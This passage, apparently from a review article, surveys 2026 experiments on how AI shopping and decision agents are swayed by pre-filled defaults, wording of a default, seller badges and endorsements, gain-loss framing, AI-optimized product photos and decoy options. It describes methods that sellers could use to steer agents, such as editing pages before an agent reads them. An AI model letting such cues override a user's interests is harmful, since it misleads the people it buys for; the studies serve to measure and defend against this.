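| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 152 | 159 | 170 |
| o3 Mini | 168 | 174 | 180 |
| GPT-5 | 172 | 177 | 180 |

GPT-4o Mini was an exception, earning between 130 and 138 points under all three rules.

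These gains can't come from following a recommendation, because the revealed cells don't tell the player which basket to take. o3 Mini accepted every default and usually fell for misleading discounts, yet it used better information at least as well as people did. Cherep and colleagues also tried tailoring the revealed cells to the models' own behavior, but for the stronger reasoning models they found it hard to improve on the cells selected for people.

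### Preselected groceries

The basket game is artificial, and its default comes with an explanation. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested a more ordinary default on newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents used a web browser in a simulated grocery shop and chose one of two products in each of six categories, such as bananas, milk and pasta. For some agents, the page opened with one product in each pair already selected.

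Each product was the default for half of these agents, so if defaults had no effect, agents would have bought the preselected product 50% of the time. They bought it about 92% of the time without reasoning, and 86% with high reasoning effort. All six models showed the effect, and the smaller model from each company was generally more susceptible than the larger one.

The user in this experiment was planning a meal for friends and asked the agent only to select its "preferred product" in each category. An agent with no other instructions has little reason to reject the preselected product. The result shows that defaults can determine choices the user has left open, but it doesn't show that they override a user's stated wishes.

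### Four ways to word the same default

The grocery shop and the basket game each presented their defaults in only one way. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) varied the sentence that introduces a default. It tested seven models, four from OpenAI and three with open weights, in two games about shared resources.

In the first game, four players each take between 0 and 30 tokens from a common pool. If they take $X$ tokens in total, the group earns $2.3X - 0.025X^2$ points, which are divided in proportion to what each player took. If everyone takes 11 tokens, each player earns 13.2 points. If everyone takes 18, each earns 9. At 23 tokens each they earn nothing, and at 30 each they lose 21 points. The group does best at about 11 or 12 tokens each, but a player can gain by taking more while the others hold back,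 and this remains true until everyone takes about 18.

In the second game, four players start with 50 units of money each and contribute between 0 and 30 to a public account. If the contributions total at least 60, each player keeps everything in their private account. Otherwise, each loses 90% of it. An equal share of the target is 15.

Each model made one choice without knowing what the other players would do. In the default conditions, the instructions ended with a pre-filled answer, such as "Your extraction this round: 26", and a sentence about it. The researchers included 26 because nothing in the first game gives a reason to choose it, so a model that moves to 26 is probably just following the default.

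They measured the effect as net pull. For a default value $d$,

$$\text{net pull} = P(d \mid d \text{ is pre-filled}) - P(d \mid \text{no default})$$

If a model has a 10% chance of answering 26 without a default and a 70% chance when 26 is pre-filled, the net pull is 0.6. A net pull of zero means the default didn't change the model's chance of giving the pre-filled answer, and a negative one means the default made that answer less likely.

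Montero-Porras and colleagues read these probabilities directly from the models instead of asking the same question hundreds of times. This limited them to models that expose the probabilities, which ruled out Claude and Gemini. They also switched reasoning off, because any text a model generates before answering would change the probabilities. Their results therefore describe models that answer immediately.

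The table gives the average net pull for each sentence, shown here with a default of 26 (the second game used 0, 15 and 30):

| Sentence after the pre-filled value | Common pool | Public account |
|---|---|---|
| "This value is pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want." | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| "The value 26 has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another." | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| "A value of 26 is shown by default; select whatever number you prefer." | 0.42 | 0.15 |
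| "The system suggests 26; choose your preferred number." | 0.70 | 0.32 |

The third sentence, which the researchers call permissive, had the weakest effect in both games. In the common-pool game it reduced the influence of cooperative defaults as well as harmful ones, so it can't be used to screen out only the bad advice.

Why it weakened the pull is unclear. Permission alone can't be the reason, because all four sentences let the model choose another number. The third and fourth end in almost the same way, but one begins by saying that a number is on display and the other by saying that the system suggests it. Models may respond to the hint that somebody recommends the number, or the phrase "whatever number you prefer" may work as an instruction to choose afresh. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the sentences differ in several words. Montero-Porras and colleagues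 make no claim about the mechanism.

### Susceptibility belongs to a model and a prompt together

Some models' responses varied more between sentences than the averages show. When the default was 18, Llama 3.3 70B answered 18 at least 99% of the time under three of the sentences and never under the permissive one. Qwen3.5 9B had a 27% chance of following the default of 26 under the first sentence, 90% under the second and fourth, and 0% under the third. GPT-5.4 went from 27% under the first sentence to 88% under the second. A test that used only one of these sentences could have classified the same model as resistant or compliant, depending on the sentence.

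Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that susceptibility to defaults depends on the combination of model and prompt, and the differences between the two games support this. With the first sentence, GPT-5.4 had an average net pull of 0.63 in the common-pool game but 0.04 in the public-account game. Llama 3.3 showed the opposite pattern, with 0.35 in the common-pool game and 0.97 in the public-account game.

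They also call wording, rather than the model's identity, the main influence on a default's pull. The evidence for that is weaker. Gemma 4 31B ignored every default in the public-account game, whatever the wording. GPT-5.1 followed the default of 26 at least 92% of the time under all four sentences, while Llama 3.3 almost never did. The permissive sentence didn't weaken the pull on every model. In the common-pool game, it pulled GPT-5.4 Nano more strongly than the first sentence did (0.74 against 0.43). Changing the sentence moved the average pull by at most 0.29, while under any one sentence in that game, results for different models and default values typically varied by about 0.4 around the average.

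Even the narrower conclusion is a problem for anyone deploying an agent, because whoever writes the sentence beside a pre-filled quantity also controls how strongly that quantity steers the agent. A safety test with different wording may not reveal the effect.

### Fewer options, weaker pull

Montero-Porras and colleagues also ran both games with only three permitted answers, 0, 15 and 30, instead of all 31 whole numbers from 0 to 30. In both games, defaults influenced answers less when there were only three options. The researchers suggest that there are already stronger reasons to choose each option on the shorter list, so a default adds less.

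Arithmetic may explain part of the difference. A model with no preference would give each of 31 answers about a 3% chance, so a default could add up to 97 percentage points. With three answers, each starts at 33% and a default can add at most 67. A second measure, which counts movement toward the default even when the model doesn't choose it, could not confirm the result. It is too early to recommend short option lists as protection against defaults.

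The same ceiling affects their finding that defaults pulled harder when they conflicted with a model's usual choice, because a default can't add much to the probability of an answer that was already likely. In the common-pool game with all 31 answers, the average net pull was 0.59 for conflicting defaults and 0.25 for defaults that matched the model's most likely choice among the values tested.

People had played the same common-pool game in an earlier experiment by Montero-Porras and other colleagues. Without a default, they took an average of 14.4 tokens in the first round. A default of 11 lowered this to 12.9, 44% of the way to the default, and a default of 23 raised it to 19.8, 63% of the way. By the same measure, the models moved 110% of the way to 11, slightly overshooting it, and 59% of the way to 23. They were therefore much more responsive than people to the cooperative default,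 but about equally responsive to the greedy one. The effect on people faded over later rounds, which the models did not play.

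## Wording, badges and endorsements

A seller usually can't set an agent's default or choose where its product appears on the page, but it can write its own listing. Cherep and colleagues ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models in their two-tab shopping experiment to measure how much one added sentence changes what agents buy.

### Ten sentences in a simulated store

Their system, ABxLab, sits between the agent and the website and edits each page before the agent reads it. In some trials it left both product pages alone. In others it added one of ten sentences under one product's title:

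| Type | What the two sentences said |
|---|---|
| Authority | Leading experts recommend it; it is the top pick of Wirecutter, a product review site |
| Popularity | It is a best seller; more than 50,000 customers have bought it |
| Scarcity | It is available only for the next hour; it is a limited edition |
| Drawback | A newer version is available; buyers can't return it |
| Incentive | It ships free; buy one and get one free |

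A drawback should push the agent toward the other product, so the analysis counts it as a cue for that other product.

The experiment had three versions, each with 50 pairs of products from the same category. In the unmatched pairs, ratings could differ by up to 10 points out of 100 and prices by up to 50%. The second version used new pairs with equal ratings. The third kept those pairs and made their prices equal too. The table shows how many percentage points a cue added to a product's chance of being chosen, averaged over the ten sentences, for nine of the models and for people:

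| Chooser | Unmatched | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2 | 36.8 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.0 | 41.8 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.7 | −8.0 | −5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
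| People | 9.9 | not tested | not tested |

For most models, cues mattered more when products were otherwise more alike. Among unmatched pairs, o3 favored the higher-rated product by 78 points, and a cue added only 8. When ratings were equal, it favored the cheaper product by 83 points. When prices were equal too, a cue added 48 points. Cherep and colleagues suggest that agents follow a rough order of priority, with ratings first, then price, then cues. The size of an advantage mattered surprisingly little. A much cheaper product did only slightly better than a somewhat cheaper one. The researchers also point out that customer ratings are often a poor guide to objective quality, so an agent that nearly always follows them isn't necessarily choosing well.

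A model can score low in the table without judging the products carefully. GPT-4.1 Nano almost always bought the product it viewed first, so a cue could rarely change its choice.

The Wirecutter endorsement had the largest average effect in all three versions, followed by "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and the best-seller line. When ratings and prices were equal, each of the ten sentences had a significant effect on average.

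Some of this influence is reasonable. Free shipping and a no-returns policy change the deal, and an endorsement from a site that tests products is some evidence of quality. The two-for-one offer is a rough test of whether agents considered the wording's value to the buyer, since most people have more use for a second bag of cookies than a second digital camera. With ratings and prices equal, the offer added 58 points for consumable goods and 49 for durable ones, which is a small difference in the sensible direction.

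### The comparison with people

Cherep and colleagues recruited 30 people, who each made 50 decisions, and showed them only the unmatched pairs. These human data can't support the researchers' claim, on their project page, that agents were "far more susceptible than humans" across all attributes and conditions.

On those pairs, a cue added 9.9 points for people. Five models responded at least three times as strongly, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. But the effect was smaller than in people for nine of the 17 models, including o3 and both Llama 4 models. The human figure is rough because it comes from only 30 participants, so o3's 7.7 points don't show that it resists cues better than people do. GPT-5's 13.4 points are also fairly close to the human figure.

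The most striking effects, of 50 to 60 points, come from pairs of products with equal ratings and prices, and people were not shown those pairs. People might also rely much more on an endorsement when two products are otherwise equal. Comparing the 9.9-point effect for people with the 62.1-point effect for GPT-4o therefore can't show how much of the gap is due to the different tasks.

Cherep and colleagues also average the effects of order, rating, price and cues into one sensitivity score. People score about 7 points, and the models range from 13 to 31, but the score counts attention to ratings and prices as susceptibility. Most of o3's high score comes from choosing better-rated products, which is a defensible way to follow an instruction to buy "the best product". The results support a narrower conclusion than the one on the project page. Several popular models were much easier to sway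 with a sentence than people were, while others responded about as much as people or less.

### What a cue is worth in money

Choice rates also have a ceiling. If a badge wins every trial between two otherwise equal products, the choice rate can't show whether it would still win if the product cost 2% more, or 20% more. *A Cue's Hidden Price* gets around this by gradually raising the price of the product with the cue. If $S(g)$ is the share of trials in which the model picks that product at a premium of $g$ percent, the price-equivalent is

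$$\text{PE} = \text{the smallest } g \text{ at which } S(g) \le 0.5$$

Suppose an endorsed pair of headphones normally costs $100, the same as its rival. A model picks it in every trial up to a premium of 8%, in 80% of trials at 12%, and in 30% at 18%. The share must pass 50% somewhere between the last two premiums, and a straight line between them gives

$$12 + (18 - 12) \times \frac{80 - 50}{80 - 30} = 15.6$$

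The endorsement is therefore worth 15.6% of the price. The seller could charge $115.60 and still win half of the choices.

The actual experiment used eight premiums from 0% to 26% and six pairs of headphones, with matched prices, ratings and specifications. Each pair went through 24 trials at each premium, which makes 1,152 trials per cue. Each product carried the cue in half of the trials and appeared first in half of them. These are the results for GPT-4o:

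| Sentence on one product | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 67% | 0.7% |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 70% | 1.3% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 100% | 21.4% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 100% | 19.8% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
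| "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing." | 99% | 2.0% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (the rival's card: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it.") | 72% | 22.3% |

At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with a serial number about as reliably as the one with 10,000 customers. But the serial number stopped mattering at a premium of about 2%, while the sales claim held out to nearly 13%, or about $17 on a $130 pair. In all, six cue conditions won at least 95% of choices at equal price, yet their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. (The sixth, not in the table, set the 10,000-customer claim against a dull sentence of similar length. It was still worth 10.6%, so the effect didn't come merely from having more text.)

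The two measures can even disagree about which cue is stronger. The scarcity notice won 95% of choices at equal price and the sentence about keeping the product only 72%, but the second was worth about 14 times as much. The reason becomes clearer if a cue gives a product a fixed advantage $\delta$ and each extra percent of price takes away $\lambda$. The two cancel when

$$\text{PE} = \frac{\delta}{\lambda}$$

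A price-equivalent can therefore be large because the cue is attractive or because the model gives little weight to price. In the researchers' fitted curves, a 1% price increase had only about a tenth as much effect when the cards described buyers keeping or returning the product as when neither card had a cue. That wording gave the product a modest lead at equal prices, but raising the product's price reduced that lead only slowly.

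The same division complicates comparisons between models. Amazon's small Nova Micro kept choosing the product with the strong sales claims at more than twice its rival's price. But when two identical products without cues differed in price by 10%, it picked the more expensive one 44% of the time, so price hardly affected its choices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reacted sharply to price. It picked the expert-recommended product 75% of the time at equal price, but the recommendation was worth a price premium of only 1.6%. The scarcity notice had the opposite effect, and Sonnet chose that product just 19% of the time.

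The source of a recommendation affected GPT-4o's choices. For coffee machines, a recommendation from "coffee experts" was worth 21.6%, compared with only 1.9% for one from "audio experts".

These figures are approximate. The value of the 10,000-customer claim ranged from 10% to more than 26% across the six pairs of headphones, and rewording the shopping request changed the figures for the strongest cues by up to 8 points. The ranking of the cues was more stable than the percentages. The study had no human participants.

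### Putting a price on first place

The same method can measure how much a model favors the first product in a list. When two products were identical and had no cues, the first could cost about 1% more than the second before GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped favoring it. The premium was 3.2% for Llama 3.3 70B, 14% for GPT-4o Mini and more than 80% for Nova Micro. Sellers can write their own cues, but the platform decides which product comes first.

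The 1% figure seems to clash with the mock store of Allouah and colleagues, where a product that moved to the top row could roughly double its price and Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 would still buy it as often. The models and layouts differed, and so did the role of price. When two products are identical, price is the only sensible reason to prefer one, so a tiny difference decides the choice. When a model chooses among eight different products, it also weighs brand, ratings and reviews. Price-equivalents from matched pairs may therefore understate what a cue or a good position is worth in an ordinary store.

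### New information and new wording

"Chosen by over 10,000 customers" gives the agent new information. If two products look the same and one has many more buyers, choosing the popular one is a reasonable bet. The price-equivalent of such a cue combines the value of the information with any effect of its presentation. The experiment can't separate the two or show whether 12.9% is too much to pay for popularity.

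Reframing adds no information, so it gives a cleaner test of presentation. *A Cue's Hidden Price* tested three reframings. It made no difference to GPT-4o whether a card gave a rating as 4.8 out of 5 or 9.6 out of 10, or whether it said 25% of shoppers or 1 in 4 chose a product. But stating the share of buyers who keep a pair of headphones, instead of the equivalent share who return them, was worth a 22.3% premium. For coffee machines, the same change was worth more than 26%, the highest premium tested. It had no effect on Llama 3.3 70B.

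Both sentences give the return rate outright, which leaves little for a buyer to infer from the wording. A defender of GPT-4o could still argue that the sentences aren't quite equivalent in practice. Sellers rarely mention returns, so one that does may seem to be warning buyers about a problem, and in a real store that would be a reasonable inference.

### Lives saved and lives lost

Gain and loss wording affects models outside shopping too. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) adapted Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem to four situations: an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. In each, the safe option kept a third of what was at risk, and the risky option kept either everything or nothing. Each situation appeared in a gain wording and a loss wording.

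When the prompt contained no other text, all six models chose the safe option less often if the options were described as losses rather than gains. The gap ranged from 27 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick, compared with 50 points among Tversky and Kahneman's students.

The researchers then let the models read up to four of seven information cards on matters such as cost, timing and the worst case. This usually narrowed the gap, shown here in percentage points:

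| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |

These results do not establish that information removes the framing effect. Most of the cards' details counted against the gamble, so under loss wording, where the models had been gambling, the cards gave them new reasons to choose the safe option. This alone would narrow the gap. The cards also described outcomes both as kept and as lost, so a model that read several of them often saw both wordings. For GPT-4o Mini, the gap was slightly larger with four cards than with none.

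For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the remaining gap came from one text, which said that 400 people "will die for certain". This text closely resembles the famous disease problem, so the models may have learned the usual human answer from their training data. They may instead have reacted to the mention of deaths. Chandramouli and Gernand didn't test which explanation is correct.

None of these models reasoned at length before answering. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles. Conversational models were highly sensitive to gain and loss wording, considerably more than the people were. Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were barely affected and usually picked the gamble with the higher expected payoff.

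### The same odds, different advice

Reasoning models look less consistent when they give advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about important decisions on health, money, education and work, or legal rights. One version of each scenario gave the chance of success, such as 60%, and another gave the chance of not succeeding, 40%. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to the proposed action.

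Changing the wording changed the answer in 32.4% of cases. The rate was 63% for GPT-4o Mini, 33% for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The most common change was from "uncertain" when the model read about success to "no" when it read about failure, followed by a change from "yes" to "uncertain". Direct reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.63%. Loss wording therefore tended to make the advice more cautious. The difference between "uncertain" and "no" could matter to a person deciding whether to have an operation.

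Framing had almost no effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro in the gambles, but it did have an effect in these situations. This may be because a model can compare two gambles by multiplying payoffs by probabilities, and the wording doesn't change the result. No such formula can settle whether a 60% chance of success justifies changing careers, because the answer depends on how much the person would mind failing.

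Zhang and colleagues checked that random variation didn't explain the changes. In a follow-up with three models and more conversational questions, repeating the same wording changed the answer 7% of the time, while switching between gain and loss wording changed it 34% of the time. Stating both probabilities in every question cut the 34% to 7%. Telling the models to work out the complementary probability and ignore the framing cut it only to 23%. These fixes make the advice more consistent, but not necessarily correct.

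### When the choice holds but the probabilities move

Most of these experiments record only what a model picks. Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of written text, so that other software can use its answers directly. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev the disease problem in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*. It chose the certain option in every trial under gain wording and in 97% of trials under loss wording. Judged by its choices alone, Jev was far less affected by the wording than people are.

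Its probabilities changed much more. Loss wording raised the probability it gave the gamble by an average of 34 points, from about 5% to about 40%. The certain option usually stayed ahead, but only just. Jev also returns a confidence score, which for two options is

$$\text{confidence} = 2p_{\max} - 1$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the option it picks. This score fell from about 90% under gain wording to between 16% and 25% under loss wording. A program that asked a human to review any decision with confidence below 50% would approve the first version automatically and send the second for review, though the facts are the same.

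In an edited version of the problem, loss wording had the opposite effect, lowering the gamble's probability by about 11 points. Jev's response to framing therefore isn't just a weaker form of the human one, and results on the famous problem can't predict even the direction of the effect on other problems.

Jev also had an unusual profile in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. The claim of 100,000 customers was worth 15.4% to it, but the 10,000-customer claim was worth only 2.0% and the expert recommendation 1.5%. It never chose a coffee machine recommended by audio experts when prices were equal. The keep-or-return wording was worth nothing by the study's measure, but at equal prices Jev always chose the first card, whichever sentence it carried. The wording was therefore weaker than Jev's preference for the first card, but it may still have had some effect. When the researchers sent the same product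 details as structured data instead of ordinary text, the value of the 10,000-customer claim rose from 2.0% to 10.8%.

### Edited photographs

Agents that read images can also respond to how a product looks. Cherep, Pranav M R and colleagues (*Visual Persuasion*, 2026) collected 100 images for each of four tasks: buying products, looking at houses, hiring candidates and booking hotels. They asked an image-editing model to make each picture more appealing while keeping the same product, building or person. Nine vision models then chose between pictures of different things, such as the original photo of one house and an edited photo of another. The models saw each pair in both orders.

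One round of editing raised a picture's chance of being chosen by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. The better methods for improving the edits step by step often added another 10 to 30 points. In the most successful method, a judge model compared two versions and explained which was better, and the editing model used that feedback to revise the losing version.

People responded in much the same way. In tests with 154 participants, the original pictures won about 30% of their comparisons, versions with one round of editing won 56% to 62%, and the final versions won 62% to 68%. One round of editing therefore raised the win rate by 26 to 32 points, which is within the range for the models. These results give little reason to think that AI agents are easier to sway than people.

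The successful edits followed recognizable themes. Hotels gained plants, warm lighting and luxury furniture. Houses appeared at twilight with better landscaping and less clutter, job candidates wore business clothes, and products moved from plain backgrounds into everyday settings. Lighting is presentation, but luxury furniture is part of what a hotel guest pays for. If the real room doesn't have it, an agent that prefers the room in the edited picture has been deceived about the facts. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that the line between presentation and substance is unclear here, and that some edits could rationally make an option more attractive.

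They also tried a defense: before the agent compared two pictures, they asked an image model to even out irrelevant differences between them. After three passes, the agent's choices were split more evenly between original and optimized pictures, but it still chose the optimized ones somewhat more often.

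## Adding, duplicating and removing options

Adding an option can change how a model chooses between the others, even if the model never picks the new one. The usual benchmark is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding a third option should not change the odds between the first two. If customers choose coffee twice as often as tea, some of each group may switch to juice when it is offered, but the rest should still choose coffee twice as often as tea.

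The principle follows from a theory of choice that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Each option $i$ has a fixed strength $v_i$, and its share of choices from a set $S$ is its share of the total strength:

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{v_i}{\sum_{j \in S} v_j}$$

The conditional logit model has this form, and so does the formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities. But a language model can still violate the principle, because it usually processes the whole list before it scores any option, so a new option can change the scores of the old ones.

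### What a copy should do

Suppose a chooser picks A and B half the time each, and someone adds an exact copy of B. The copy is as strong as B, so independence predicts that each of the three options is chosen a third of the time. The odds of A over B stay even, but A loses a third of its choices to a duplicate of B. If the copy instead takes choices only from B, A keeps 50%, B and its copy get 25% each, and the odds of A over B double.

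The economist Gerard Debreu raised this problem in 1960 with two recordings of the same piece of music. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) recounts how later writers turned the recordings into a red bus and a blue bus. A commuter indifferent between driving and taking the bus shouldn't drive less because the bus company painted half its buses blue, so violating independence is not always a mistake. A seller could also easily exploit a chooser that strictly obeyed independence, raising B's combined share from 50% to 80% by listing B four times.

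### How a decoy can raise another option's share

The attraction effect occurs when adding a decoy that is worse than option A in every respect increases A's share of choices. Luce's theory rules this out, as does any theory in which the chooser gives each option a value that doesn't depend on the other options available, then picks the one with the highest value.

A theory can allow the attraction effect only if the list can change how the chooser judges or notices the options. For example, the chooser might judge options by their rank on each feature. In the earlier example, printer A costs $100 and has four stars, while printer B costs $200 and has five. Suppose the chooser gives price a weight of 40% and stars 60%. With two printers, the better one on each feature gets that feature's full weight, so A's share is 40% and B's is 60%.

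Now add a decoy that costs $130 and has three stars. With three printers, first place on a feature earns two-thirds of its weight and second place earns one-third. A comes first on price and second on stars:

$$P(A) = \tfrac{2}{3} \times 40\% + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 60\% \approx 47\%$$

B is now last on price, so it gets only two-thirds of 60%, or 40%. The decoy gets the remaining 13%. A's share has risen and A now leads, though neither A nor B has changed.

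Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, show that a related rule allows the attraction effect but not the compromise effect, in which an option is chosen more often because a new, more extreme option makes it the middle choice. If three printers range from cheap and low-quality to expensive and high-quality, the middle one ranks second on both price and quality. Its score is then always the average of the other two scores, so it can't beat both.

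A decoy can also work through attention. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (Li, Tang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a model in which people consider only the options they notice and any others those bring to mind. Suppose a buyer would choose A but notices it only half the time. If the buyer also has an independent 50% chance of noticing a decoy that always brings A to mind, the chance of considering A rises to 75%. The decoy doesn't have to be available, so a sold-out product left on the page could have the same effect.

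### Adding options to Jev

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, October 2026) reports a test of Jev, the model that returns probabilities instead of text. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, then made nearly 300,000 calls to the model. Most tasks involved sorting customers' messages by purpose. For each message, the researchers offered Jev the correct label (A) and the wrong label it had rated most probable (B), then added a third.

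These are the results for messages to a bank:

| Added label | Typical change in the odds of A over B | Top choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated subject | 1.22 times | 5.6% |
| Random banking label | 1.22 times | 5.8% |
| Similar to A | 1.36 times | 5.3% |
| Similar to B | 1.38 times | 5.4% |
| Paraphrase of B | 1.68 times | 14.7% |

A figure of 1.22 means that the odds typically rose or fell by that factor, after the researchers subtracted random variation. The odds column covers only messages for which both labels had at least a 5% probability. The last column covers all messages. For comparison, repeating an identical question changed the top choice about 1% of the time. Even the unrelated labels shifted the odds, though Jev gave them only about 0.1% of the probability. Their presence must have changed how Jev scored A and B, because they took too few choices from either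 to explain the shift.

Placing a similar label beside B drew probability away from B and raised the odds of A by about 10% on average. This is the opposite of an attraction effect, which would have made B more likely. Psychologists call it a similarity effect, in which a new option competes most with whatever it resembles. A label similar to A had no detectable effect on average when it came last in the list. This was not a test of true decoys, because a label that resembles B isn't inferior to B in every respect. Rajput and colleagues leave that test to future work.

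The paraphrase is the closest match to the copy in the bus example. Among messages where both labels were plausible, adding it lowered A's average probability only from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas independence predicts about 49%. Jev therefore mostly treated the paraphrase as a substitute for B, though it gave B a higher probability (23.6%) than the paraphrase (12.4%). The odds of A over B rose by a factor of about 1.4, between the 1 that independence predicts and the 2 that full substitution would give.

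Longer lists distorted the odds more. With 255 options, mostly from unrelated subjects, the odds typically shifted by a factor of 2.8, enough to turn a probability of 70% into 46% or 86%. Accuracy fell only from 85% to 81%. The longer list therefore matters most to software that acts when a probability passes a threshold, because a threshold tuned on one list may be wrong for another.

Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option made the scores almost independent of the list. But choosing the option with the highest score was 8.7 points less accurate than letting Jev choose from the list. Kev-4B, a small model that scores each option separately, had a similar problem. Its odds hardly changed when the researchers added a label, but adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer lowered the probability of the right one. Kev-4B's accuracy also fell faster than Jev's as the list grew.

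*Rigel-Ladon* (2026) found the same similarity effect in another model of this kind. It also compared the correct answer with each wrong answer separately. In 22% to 38% of the errors on its longest lists, the correct answer won every pairwise comparison but still lost when all the options appeared together, which could not happen under independence.

### When averages imitate substitution

Combined choices can violate independence even if no single choice does. Bakshi and colleagues asked four language models to pick the best of two or three anonymous answers to users' prompts. Some of the answers came from closely related models, such as two versions of Llama. When one Llama model's answer was already competing with an unrelated model's, adding an answer from the other Llama took choices mostly from the first Llama. The unrelated model's odds over the first Llama were about 10% higher than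 when the added answer came from a third company's model of similar strength.

When the researchers compared choices within each prompt, the shift shrank to about 3% and they could no longer distinguish it from zero, though two of the four judges still showed it clearly. Part of the overall effect probably arises because related models do well on the same prompts. Suppose half the prompts are math questions and half ask for poems, and both Llamas beat an outsider on all the math and lose to it on all the poems. The outsider wins half of its contests with one Llama. After the second Llama joins, the outsider still wins half and the Llamas win a quarter each, so the outsider's odds over the first Llama double, even though the outsider and the first Llama compare as before on every prompt. A shop's total sales could show the same pattern just because its customers want different things.

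### Decoys in agents and simulated consumers

Experiments with true decoys have produced conflicting results. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters and found a consistent attraction effect. Adding an inferior candidate as a decoy made the models more likely to choose the candidate who was clearly better than the decoy over a rival who was not. The effect persisted even when the prompt warned about decoys. *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) found both attraction and compromise effects in several GPT models. The option set also affected the models' answers when they were asked for suggestions or lists of pros and cons, so decoys may influence advice as well as delegated choices.

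Kevin Bösch's *Biased Decisions of Large Language Models* (2025) extended this research to agents that operate interfaces. Halimeh and colleagues, who include Bösch, report that the study found the decoy effect in such agents too. They don't give the effect's size, so it is hard to compare with the effects of defaults or badges.

Models that imitate particular consumers did not show the same effects. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave 501 people choices of printers, televisions and phone plans. They gave the same choices to each person's "digital twin", a language model prompted with that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The people showed an attraction effect, but the twins didn't. The people showed no compromise effect on average, although the more attentive ones did. The twins showed a significant compromise effect in the opposite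 direction.

These products were new, so they could not have been in the twins' training data. Even without a decoy, the twins also chose the option the decoy was meant to help much more often than people did, which left less room for a decoy to raise that option's share. Either way, a company that used such twins to predict a decoy's effect on its customers would have been wrong.

A decoy can also change how strongly a model prefers one option without changing which it prefers. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave 12 models investment portfolios with different expected returns and risks, without letting them reason first. The models reliably preferred a portfolio with both a better return and a better risk. But adding a third, clearly worse portfolio changed the odds between the original two. On an index where 1 means those odds are fully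 independent of the added portfolio, the models scored from 0.12 (Gemma 4 31B) to 0.92 (Llama 3.1 8B), with GPT-4o at 0.30 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.50. The order of preference was fairly stable, so the added portfolio would usually affect the final choice only when the original two were close.

### Leaving out "none of these"

Removing the option to choose nothing can make a weak preference look strong. In one example from Basu Mallik and colleagues, a shopper cares about two features, and a different product is best on each. Under one of their choice rules, the shopper picks the three products 18%, 3% and 1% of the time, and buys nothing the other 78%. If the shopper had to buy something and the odds between the products stayed the same, they would pick the favorite 18/22, or 82%, of the time.

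An AI agent can also be left without a good option. If a tool accepts only the names of three hotels, and all three are over the user's budget, any valid answer is a bad one. An "ask the user" option matters when the right choice depends on something only the user knows, such as whether the trip might be canceled. An ordinary language model can sometimes ask a question even when that isn't a listed option. But *Nudging Decision Models* (2026) explains that models like Jev only choose among predefined options, so they can't ask unless the designer has included that option.

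Removing an answer can change how likely a model is to give the others, even if it rarely gives the removed one. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) illustrates this with a survey question about how important family is. With the rarely chosen answer "not at all important" on the list, a model might give "very important" a probability of 84% and "not very important" 7%. Without it, those figures might become 75% and 15%, and the odds of "very important" over "not very important" would fall from 12:1 to 5:1.

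### Forced choices in tests of values

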